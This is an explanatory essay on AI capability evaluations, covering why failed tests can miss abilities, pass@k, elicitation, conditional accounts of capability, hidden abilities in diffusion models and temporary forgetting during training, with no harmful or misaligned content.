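# When to delay or repeat a capability evaluation before concluding that an AI system lacks an ability

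## What a capability test does and how it can miss an ability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them. They look mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A pass is usually easier to interpret than a failure, although it can mislead when the test questions have leaked into the training data. A failure may mean that the system lacks the ability, or that the test came at a bad moment in training, stopped too soon, allowed too few tries or posed the task badly. Evaluators therefore have to decide when to test, how often to repeat the test, and how much failure justifies reporting that an ability is absent.

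### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems at issue are built around language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, the developer's software repeatedly feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each such update is a training step. From time to time the developer saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints of one model can differ in what they can do even when they have the same product name.

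The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing an AI model. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model mainly learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The result is a base model, which holds a lot of information but may respond to a question by adding more questions.

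Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and a reward or penalty for each one determines how the weights change. The reward may come from human raters or, where answers can be verified, as in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and many continue fine-tuning after release. According to the same report, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A model fresh from pre-training may therefore be far less capable than its developer can make it.

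Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 small programming problems for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and gave several models one try at each. A general-purpose model with 12 billion weights solved none. Codex, which they made by fine-tuning a model of that kind on 159 gigabytes of public code, solved 28.8%, and a version fine-tuned further on correct standalone functions solved 37.7%. It would have been accurate to report that the general-purpose model failed every problem, but wrong to conclude that more training would not help.

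### One evaluation from task to score

AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, includes a "capture the flag" test. In this standard computer security exercise, the player has to find a secret string of characters, the flag, hidden on a computer.

The test begins with a prompt, the text that sets the task. In this example, the prompt casts the model as a capture-the-flag player, gives the flag's format, and instructs the model to explore the system and submit what it finds. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator adds a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Here the tools are a command line and the programming language Python, both inside an isolated machine. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command.

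This loop needs a stopping rule. The tutorial's version ends after 30 messages, but an evaluator can also limit time, money or tokens. A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt before the evaluator's software stops the run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count the input, the output and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they put the usual published limit at about 64,000 tokens per question and allowed 5 million in their own runs.

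An evaluator also chooses how many attempts to allow. An attempt can mean an answer submitted within a run, and the tutorial allows up to three of these. It can also mean a fresh run, in which the model has no memory of the earlier one. A model's output is partly random, so two fresh runs at the same task can end differently. McFadyen and colleagues made five fresh runs at every task. They also varied the feedback the model received after submitting an answer. In one condition the software showed whether the answer was correct, and in the other it only acknowledged receipt.

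The last part of a test is the grading rule. The tutorial's test passes the model if its submitted answer contains the flag. Other tests run the model's program to see whether it works, or use a second language model as the grader when correct answers can take many forms. Small choices in any part of a test can change the score. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has warned that results can depend on the order of the answer options or on whether a question is multiple-choice, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

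AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a larger test from April 2026 with the same parts. The task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI gave Anthropic's model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the whole attack in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. A grading rule that counted only complete attacks would have recorded the other seven attempts as failures and missed the model's partial progress.

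### Null results, false negatives and elicitation

Claude Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment. This was a null result, a term that covers both tests in which no attempt succeeds and comparisons in which researchers detect no difference. For example, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI help on completing a multistage biology task.

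A null result may be accurate, or it may be a false negative, meaning that the system has the ability but the test did not show it. The score alone is not enough to tell which, and evaluators also dispute what it means to lack an ability. When Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower simulation in April, AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the institute tested a newer checkpoint, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That success does not prove that the April result was a false negative, because the weights had changed in between. But a general conclusion about Mythos Preview based on the April result would have been out of date within weeks.

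Evaluators try to avoid false negatives through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, fine-tuning or longer runs to get a system to show an ability it has. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

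A refusal can hide an ability. A model with safety training may decline to answer a question about pathogens that it could answer well, and a careless grader would count the refusal as ignorance. Some developers therefore keep versions with reduced safety restrictions for testing only, a practice recommended in *Frontier Capability Assessments* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Even good elicitation at launch can miss abilities. *The Elicitation Game* reports numerous cases in which researchers and users drew hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

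### Counting attempts with pass@k

Since a model can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next, evaluators need a measure that takes the number of attempts into account. The usual one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The direct way to measure it is to make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the answer then swings widely from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues popularised a steadier method. The evaluator makes a larger number of attempts, n, counts the successes, c, and calculates

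pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

The Last Ones is a small example, with n = 10 and c = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts out of ten, and 35 of them contain only failures. So pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71, while pass@1 is 0.30. If AISI had made one attempt instead of ten, it would have had a 70% chance of reporting that the model could not complete the attack. With three attempts, the chance would still have been 29%. These figures are rough because they come from only ten runs.

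Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each. Codex's success rate on one problem shown in the paper was 0.5% per attempt, so a test with a single attempt would record a failure 199 times in 200.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. The best version of Codex solved 44.5% of the problems when the researchers picked one of a hundred programs by the model's confidence, and 77.5% when they picked using automatic tests. An intruder can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but a novice with a hundred candidate laboratory protocols would find it much harder to tell which one works. For that kind of task, pass@100 may overstate the danger.

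### What depends on a negative result

Many large developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without safeguards. Developers then test new models for these abilities. In one common approach, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that an attacker would need and could not easily get elsewhere. If the test finds that the model lacks the skill, the developer can argue from that result alone that the risk is low even without safeguards.

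Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company treated the model as having abilities relevant to the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not those relevant to novel ones. Anthropic reasoned that the model differed only modestly from a predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that model. It then released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to two earlier models. If testers had missed an ability to help with novel weapons, Anthropic would have chosen those safeguards based on a mistaken assessment.

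Outsiders do not always accept such findings. In a review of Anthropic's next large model, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short of the novel-weapons threshold but complained that nobody could tell what score would have crossed it (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*). He also rejected a negative finding about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR, an independent evaluation group, had just estimated a speedup of roughly 1.9 times inside the company, though for a somewhat different internal model.

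Governments rely on negative results too. AISI's tests inform the British government's view of AI risks, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of this testing into law. CSIS urges US agencies that buy advanced AI systems to require recurring evaluations, arguing that pre-release tests cannot predict every risk.

If a model scores too low on an ordinary benchmark, the product looks worse than it is, and the developer can correct that impression later. If a test misses an ability to help with weapons or network attacks, anyone with access to the model may be able to get that help, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may err on the side of testing too many models, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running extra tests. Safeguards also block legitimate requests, but according to the *International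 AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added them to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

### How a test comes to miss an ability

A test can miss an ability if it is run during or just after a change in training, when the new material has temporarily disturbed something the model could already do. The model may also have more training ahead, in which case the result can be right about the checkpoint but wrong as a forecast. Perhaps nobody has yet found the prompt, tool or fine-tuning that brings out the ability. The run may have reached its budget limit while the model was still making progress, or the evaluator may have made too few attempts to see something the model does only occasionally.

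## What it means for a system to lack an ability

Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at breaking into a test server, all ten fail, and the evaluator reports that the model cannot do it. A reader could take that report in any of four ways:

- The system did not do it on this test. In these attempts, with one checkpoint, prompt, set of tools, budget and grading rule, there were no successes.
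- The system would not do it under any reasonable prompt and tools. With the weights unchanged, nothing in a stated range of prompts, scaffolds and budgets would raise its success rate to a level that matters.
- The system does it less often than a stated rate. Under one specified set-up, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is below some figure, such as 1%.
- Modest further training would not get the system to do it. No extra training within a stated limit of data and computation would produce a version that succeeds.

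Only the failure on the test has been observed. The other three statements are about attempts that nobody has made, and each requires the evaluator to specify something: which prompts and tools count as reasonable, what rate, or how much training.

Let p(w, B) be the chance that a model with weights w succeeds in one attempt under conditions B, which cover the prompt, tools, budget and grading rule. Ten failures are evidence about p for one w and one B. A claim about rate is that p(w, B) < r for some ceiling r. A claim about all reasonable prompts and tools puts a ceiling on p(w, B) for every B in a stated set, and a claim about training puts one on p(w′, B) for every w′ that the permitted training could produce from w. Because the permitted training includes no training at all, w is one of these w′ and the ceiling also applies to the system as it stands, but a system that fails as it stands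 may still succeed after modest training.

One model can fit some of these descriptions and not others. Suppose its chance of breaking into the server is 1% with a plain prompt, 4% with a command line and 60% after a day of fine-tuning. Ten attempts with the plain prompt will all fail about 90% of the time. Even with the command line, the model succeeds less than once in twenty attempts on average. But if a 4% chance is enough to worry about, the claim that no reasonable tools would help is false, and the claim that a day of training would not help is clearly false.

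Researchers differ over what it means to lack an ability. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This definition is easy to apply, but it means a model can gain or lose an ability when someone rewrites the prompt. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. On that definition, a single failed item is "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the wording may have been ambiguous or the grading software may have misread the answer.

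### The conditional account of capability

The most developed answer comes from philosophy. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, find faults in simpler definitions and propose that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed at the task were it "trying".

To have an ability, a model must succeed reliably across a range of questions. The simplest definition would require only one success on one question under one set of conditions. Against this, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any text, including the right answer to any question, but hardly anyone would say it has the corresponding abilities.

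Requiring reliable success under one fixed set of conditions is still too strict. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may fail in a dim room without having lost the skill. Cognitive scientists call the skill "competence" and its display on a given occasion "performance". A language model's performance likewise varies with the prompt, and even with how the software splits text into tokens, while the weights stay the same. This suggests that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin take this to be most practitioners' working view.

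They object that the working view counts coincidental success as an ability. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding the numbers. A model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark raises the same problem on a larger scale.

So they add a condition. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across questions when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call a model's output being best explained this way "trying", without assuming that models have intentions. They also offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24, but not when the evaluator changes something that doesn't, such as "what is" to "what is the sum of". With the instruction to output 57, changing 23 to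 24 makes no difference, so the model was not trying to add.

The evaluator would run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs where the model was not trying, and score the rest, so refusals would not count as failures. Harding and Sharadin explain that a model trained to refuse requests for hate speech tries less often, but would succeed about as well when it did try. They add that the evidence is weaker when few attempts remain. Five correct answers and 95 refusals give an evaluator much less evidence than 100 correct answers.

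On this account, showing that a system lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. A single set of conditions under which the system succeeds is enough to show the ability, but the system lacks it only if it would fail under every set. Evaluators can try only some of these, so a negative finding also rests on a judgement that the system would have failed under the rest.

### Objections to the conditional account

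An old objection to accounts of this kind is that some people would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose refusal training is so effective that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It seems natural to say that this model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin reply with an optional amendment, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the probability of the relevant outputs. Philosophers dispute whether the amendment works for human abilities, but it helps evaluators by making the question partly about rates, which they can measure.

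The philosopher Schwarz gives a different case in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*. Rising water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. You can block only one shaft, and you don't know which one they are in. If you tried to save them, you would block A because you like the letter, and they happen to be in A. Bob is in the same position but would block B because he prefers that letter. On the conditional account, you can save the miners because you would succeed if you tried, and Bob cannot because he would fail. This seems absurd. Schwarz would say that in one sense both of you can save them, since each could block shaft A, and that in another sense neither can, since neither knows which shaft to block.

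A commenter replied with the example of two people in a timed maze. Each uses a sensible rule for choosing turns, but only one of the rules suits this maze. Here it does seem natural to say that only one of them can solve it. Schwarz shared that intuition but was left unsure about a variant.

Testing AI systems on many questions considerably weakens the objection. Over a hundred mines with the miners placed at random, you and Bob would each save about half the groups. But security evaluators often have only one or two simulated networks, so the objection still applies to their tests. If two models guess equally blindly, the one whose habitual first guess happens to suit the network will look capable.

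Harding and Sharadin also concede that an evaluator cannot always tell from a model's behaviour what it is trying to do. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the evaluator cannot use half of their behavioural test. They suggest that the evaluator may then have to examine the model's internal computation.

### An image generator with a hidden ability

The experiment in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) is a concrete case for applying these definitions. The researchers trained small diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The prompt was a set of numbers giving a colour and a size. The training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 of each. The researchers withheld small blue circles from training and tested whether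 the models could produce them. A separate network judged the colour and size of each result.

They trained five models from different random starting points and tested checkpoints along the way, using three methods:

- An ordinary prompt gave the numbers for "blue" and "small" in the form used in training. Some models produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps. Others never did.
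- "Overprompting" exaggerated the colour, for example by moving the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).
- A "latent intervention" left the prompt alone and altered the model's internal representation of it, strengthening the part that corresponded to blue and weakening the part for large.

Overprompting and the latent intervention both worked consistently from about 6,000 steps in every run. For about 2,000 steps after that, and indefinitely in some runs, ordinary prompts failed to elicit the unseen combination even though the models could produce it.

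The alternative methods failed on earlier checkpoints, which is evidence that an exaggerated prompt does not simply give the model the answer. Until about 6,000 training steps, a request for a small blue circle tended to produce something close to one of the training types. Colour and size then began to vary separately in the output, and the alternative methods started to work at the same point.

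Park and colleagues inferred that the model first became able to combine colour and size, and later learned to connect ordinary prompts to that ability. To check this, they took the embedding module, the small network that converts the prompt into an internal representation, from the final checkpoint and put it into earlier ones. If the rest of the model could combine colour and size by 6,000 steps, the transplant should make ordinary prompts work from then on. The main text reports that it did in cases where the final model responded to ordinary prompts. According to the appendix, however, the transplant worked at around the expected time for only some of the five starting points, and the two parts of the model "might" have separate roles in some runs.

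That makes the transplant the weakest part of the case. It also uses weights from later in training, so strictly speaking it tests a new model built from two checkpoints. Overprompting provides the clearest evidence because it changes only the input.

The gap was wider in photographs of faces. When the researchers withheld images of women wearing hats from training, ordinary prompts had not produced such images after 2 million training steps, while latent interventions began to succeed at around 500,000. The researchers hypothesised that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly during training. They acknowledged that their evidence came mainly from simple synthetic images, and the paper contains no comparable experiment on a language model.

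Later work on image generators mostly fits the pattern. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reproduces and explains the course of learning in a simplified mathematical task. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports evidence that trained generators already encode combinations missing from their training data, provided the data included the separate elements. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) used pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes and made some shapes or colours scarce in the training data. Prompts soon became unreliable, but adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations often still produced the right picture. However, when the training captions left a feature out, the models did not learn to separate it from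 the others, and neither prompting nor adding a vector was an effective way to produce it.

In one of Park and colleagues' runs, ordinary prompts succeed at 8,000 training steps. At 7,000 steps, the model fails an ordinary test and has a low success rate under ordinary prompts, but modest further training would help, since 1,000 more steps would fix the problem. Whether the model would fail under every reasonable prompt depends on what counts as reasonable. Overprompting surely does, since any user could type in different numbers. A latent intervention requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads the weights has but a customer using a website does not.

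### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues had to calculate their steering vectors from images of the combination they wanted. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the vectors supplied information about the answer, much as training would, so the model may not have had the ability beforehand. Fine-tuning makes this doubt stronger. If a model fails every question and then passes after fine-tuning, the training may have either uncovered an ability or created one.

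Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can look identical beforehand, with the same score of zero. The difference matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to uncover a hidden ability with little data, while teaching a new one takes more. They propose to measure how much usable information the model absorbs from the training data:

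EDL = (sum of the losses on the n training examples, each taken before the model trains on it) − n × (average loss of the final model on new examples)

The loss on an example depends on the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one eighth gives 3 bits. Suppose there are 100 training examples and the final model's average loss on new examples is 0.2 bits, which is 20 bits for 100 examples. If the loss during training was 3 bits on each of the first five examples and 0.2 on each of the rest, the EDL is 34 − 20 = 14 bits. If the loss averaged 2 bits over all 100, the EDL is 200 − 20 = 180 bits. A large improvement with an EDL of only 14 bits suggests that the model already had most of the ability before training. A low EDL without any improvement does not suggest this, since training on random labels also gives an EDL near zero.

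Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model, but they accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original. No natural boundary separates modest training from extensive training, so an evaluator has to state how much counts as modest. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), a small language model that had struggled with arithmetic problems involving zero passed 60% accuracy once the researchers included 64 examples in its training data, and 90% with 1,024. Whether modest training would have been enough depends on how many examples the evaluator allows and what accuracy the task requires.

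### A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts

Suppose a model writes a working attack program in one attempt out of a thousand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two success-rate thresholds: one close to zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a much higher one, above which the model solves the task reliably. It counts only reliable success as a capability, to exclude "lucky guesses". By that standard, the model in our example lacks the ability, even though it can occasionally succeed.

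UNIFORM, which picks each token at random from 50,000, has about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer. A model that produces it once in a thousand tries does far better than that, and something in its training must account for the difference. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the same rate would be far worse than guessing. An evaluator therefore needs to know the success rate expected from chance before deciding whether a rare success is evidence of an ability.

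How much the rarity matters depends on the software around the model. If the scaffold runs each program, checks whether it works and tries again, up to 1,000 times, the combined system succeeds about 63% of the time (pass@1,000), assuming independent attempts, though the model alone rarely does. Without such a check, Schwarz's distinction applies, because a user with a thousand programs can do something that amounts to launching the attack but doesn't know which action that is. A later section covers how many failures it takes to rule out a rate this low.

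Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability vary with the ability, and note that even a single success may be concerning for some harmful outputs. This seems to apply to an attack program that the user can test in private and run again.

### A model that needs a calculator

A model that gets the product of two eight-digit numbers wrong on its own but right with a calculator lacks the ability to multiply such numbers unaided. If the task is to give correct products by any means, the model with a calculator can do it.

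Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat the surrounding software as background conditions. On this view, a calculator is a background condition for the model, as good lighting is for the person judging vases. They add that this is largely a matter of convention. If every evaluation of a model includes the same tool, it makes sense to count the tool as part of the model, and a sufficiently elaborate scaffold may amount to a new model.

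With enough help from tools, any model might look capable. In the extreme case, the scaffold contains the answer and the model copies it out. Harding and Sharadin exclude such prompts because the best explanation of the output is then that the model is repeating what it received. However, their behavioural test cannot show whether the model or the calculator did the multiplication, because in both cases the answer changes when a digit in the question changes and stays the same when the question is reworded. An evaluator can assess the model's own contribution by giving the same tool to a weaker model and comparing the results.

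In a security test, what the model can do unaided is often irrelevant, because an attacker will use a calculator, a search engine and any freely available attack software. If the model fails without those tools, the evaluator learns what it can do unaided but little about what an attacker could do with it.

### Which claim a safety decision needs

A failed test is not enough by itself, because users can change the evaluator's prompt and tools. When a developer offers a model only through its own servers and allows no fine-tuning, it needs evidence before release that no prompt or tool a user could reasonably supply would bring out the dangerous ability. That claim needs to include a success rate, which should reflect how many attempts an attacker can make and whether the attacker can recognise success. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 10,000 attempts yield about ten successes.

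Protections around a model can support releasing it without showing that it lacks an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model behind the filter can still do the harmful task, even though the filtered service cannot.

If the developer publishes the weights, sells access to fine-tuning or cannot rule out theft, it needs to support the stronger claim that the model would not gain the ability from any further training an attacker could afford. A developer deciding whether to continue training its own model should instead consider the amount of training planned for its next run, which may be far more than an attacker could afford.

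## Whether abilities need time to settle after a training change

A model's weights stay exactly as the last training step left them, so a model that fails a task today has the same chance of success next month if the prompt, tools and budget are the same. People, by contrast, sometimes perform a new skill better after a night's sleep than at the end of practice, because the brain goes on changing after practice stops, a process psychologists call consolidation. Delaying an evaluation of a model helps only when something is still changing, such as the weights during a training run or the notes that an assistant keeps between conversations.

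Psychologists also distinguish performance from learning, and this distinction applies to models better than sleep does. The review *Learning versus performance* (2015) defines performance as what a teacher can observe during practice, and learning as relatively permanent changes in understanding and skill. Performance is often an unreliable sign of learning. *Exploring Whether Making Second-Language Vocabulary Learning Difficult Enhances Retention and Transfer* (Healy, Schneider and Kole, 2025) reports six experiments in which college students learned pairs of French and English words. The difficulty varied, for example with the number of words in a set or the direction of translation. Students in the harder conditions generally did worse on an immediate test, but as well as the others or better a week later.

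A model's score can also change after the model has learned something, but the change comes from further training, so evaluators need to measure the delay in training steps rather than days.

### Updates that take effect over several steps

A single batch of training data can take several steps to have its full effect. The optimiser, the part of the training software that turns measured errors into weight changes, usually has momentum. This means that it moves the weights according to a running average of recent corrections, not just the latest one. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, the average at step t is

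m(t) = 0.9 × m(t − 1) + 0.1 × g(t)

where g(t) is the correction calculated from the batch at step t. The batch contributes a tenth of its correction at its own step, nine-tenths of that amount at the next step, and so on. After n steps the weights have received 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the total, which is 10% after one step, 65% after ten and 99.5% after fifty. These figures are approximate because many optimisers also rescale the correction for each weight.

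*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports this delay in OLMo, an open language model with public intermediate checkpoints. The researchers resumed training from several checkpoints and replaced part of an ordinary batch with passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences. Some repeated a sentence from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several sentences. After every training step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending.

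The probability rose over several steps after the model trained on a passage, a delay Chang and colleagues attribute to momentum. They looked for the peak within 50 steps of each exposure because only about 0.5% of the correction remains to be applied after that. The peak can come much earlier than the 50-step limit.

After the peak, the probability fell again as training continued on other text. Chang and colleagues measure what is left with a ratio:

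retained share = (score now − score before the first exposure) / (score at the peak − score before the first exposure)

The score is the logarithm of the probability. If it was −12 before the model saw the passage, −8 at the peak and −11 some time later, the model has kept a quarter of the gain. When the researchers showed the model the same passage ten times, it gained more than from ten paraphrases but also forgot faster. By step 2,000 the improvements were similar. An evaluator should therefore test near the peak to find out whether the model took in a passage, and much later to find out what the finished model will remember.

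If training stops one step after a batch, 90% of that batch's correction stays in the optimiser's running average and never reaches the weights, however long evaluators wait. In a large training run, the missing correction is trivial. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained a model with about 120 billion weights on 25 trillion tokens, using a momentum setting of 0.9 and 25 million tokens per step. Fifty steps cover about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.005% of that run.

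The loss matters more when an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a few examples to draw out an ability and tests it immediately. If the only example of some format is in the last batch, that example has had only about a tenth of its effect on the model by the time of the test. Training on the examples several times largely avoids this.

### Drops in older abilities when new training begins

A much larger effect appears when a developer starts training a model on something new. The model's older abilities can drop sharply and then partly or fully recover. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) named this pattern the stability gap. Researchers had mostly overlooked it because they tested models only after finishing training on each task, while De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step.

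In one experiment, an image classifier learned 100 kinds of object in 20 groups, one group after another. To limit forgetting, the researchers mixed stored examples from earlier groups into each new batch. At the end of training, the model's accuracy averaged 32.9% over all the groups. Its lowest accuracy on each earlier group, at any point after it had learned that group, averaged 0.5%, which is no better than guessing. The steepest drop within ten training steps averaged 57 percentage points. Accuracy recovered only partially, and by the end it was about 32 points lower on the earlier groups, on average, than just after the model had learned them.

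The drop is larger when the new material is less like the old. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in three stages, rotating the digits further at each stage. When they increased the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees per stage, the final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy during training fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. Testing only at the end of training would have missed most of the difference.

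Their explanation divides each weight update into two parts:

update = α × (correction for the new task) + (1 − α) × (correction for the old tasks)

where α sets the balance. When the new task begins, the model is already fitting the stored old examples well, so they call for almost no correction. The new task therefore determines nearly all of the first few updates, and these damage the older abilities. Errors on the old examples then grow, the second correction grows with them, and the model relearns what it lost. On this account, recovery depends on further training on old examples. A checkpoint saved at the bottom of the drop would stay there however long the evaluator waited.

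The drop can occur even when the model keeps training on all the old examples. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained an image classifier on all the data from every task so far, and its accuracy on the first task still fell severely each time a new task arrived. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) report a stability gap even when the new data has the same distribution as the old and only arrives separately. A developer therefore cannot rule out a drop just because a new dataset resembles the previous one or includes all the old data.

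The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained small networks on two simulated balancing problems, one of which involved keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Each problem came in three versions with the same physics and rewards, but each version applied a different mathematical transformation to the numbers describing position and movement. The researchers introduced the versions one at a time and kept training on all the earlier ones in equal shares. They ran each of four learning algorithms 50 times and tested the networks every 15 simulation steps during the first 30,000 steps of each new version.

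With every algorithm, performance on earlier versions dropped sharply after at least one change and then recovered partly or completely. Pusch and colleagues call the drops substantial but plot them without giving percentages. They reset the optimiser and the stored experience at each change, which might have caused the drops, but the drops persisted when they kept both.

They also took the checkpoints saved at the end of successive stages and blended their weights in varying proportions. For two of the four algorithms, the blends did about as well on the first version as the checkpoints did, even though performance had dropped during training between those checkpoints. So in those cases a path of good weights connected one checkpoint to the next, but training took a worse path. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the experiment is evidence that such drops can happen,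 but it can't be used to estimate how large they would be in a language model.

### The same drop in language models

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, found a similar curve in language models. They continued pre-training OpenLlama, a general-purpose model with 3 billion weights, on 50 billion tokens of medical text. They measured its average accuracy on four sets of medical questions every 5 billion tokens. The score fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its original level. A smaller model, TinyLlama, showed the same pattern.

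While the test score was falling, the model was getting steadily better at predicting medical encyclopaedia text, which suggests that it was learning medicine from the start. Guo and colleagues propose that the new training disturbed its general ability to follow instructions, which it needed to answer the questions. Its scores on everyday common-sense questions also fell and then recovered, which fits this explanation but does not establish it, since the researchers did not measure instruction-following separately. They also tested too rarely to find the lowest score, which could have come early in the first 5 billion tokens and been lower than their first reading.

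If a developer trains a model on biology papers and tests it a tenth of the way through, the model may score lower on biology questions than it did before the training. An evaluator could conclude that the papers do not help, although the finished model will be better at biology than the original.

How long the drop lasts depends on the training data. Guo and colleagues found that OpenLlama recovered faster when they trained it several times on the best 5 billion tokens instead of once on all 50 billion. Using a mixture of sources similar to the original training data also helped. Combining these methods raised the model's average medical score from 36.2% to 40.7% with 40% of the original training budget. A waiting period that suits one dataset may therefore be too short for another.

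### Temporary loss and lasting loss

One way to find out whether a loss is temporary is to keep training and watch the score. A faster way is to retrain the model briefly on the old task. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, such as a person's date of birth. Next they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Continuing this training raised it only to about 20%.

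The researchers then took checkpoints from throughout this process, fine-tuned each one on half of the original questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so a model that no longer held the facts in the second half would have scored close to zero. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the checkpoint from the end of training scored 96%, so most of the facts were still in the weights. The model had lost the connection between the questions and the facts, which Zheng and colleagues call task alignment. They call this kind of drop spurious forgetting.

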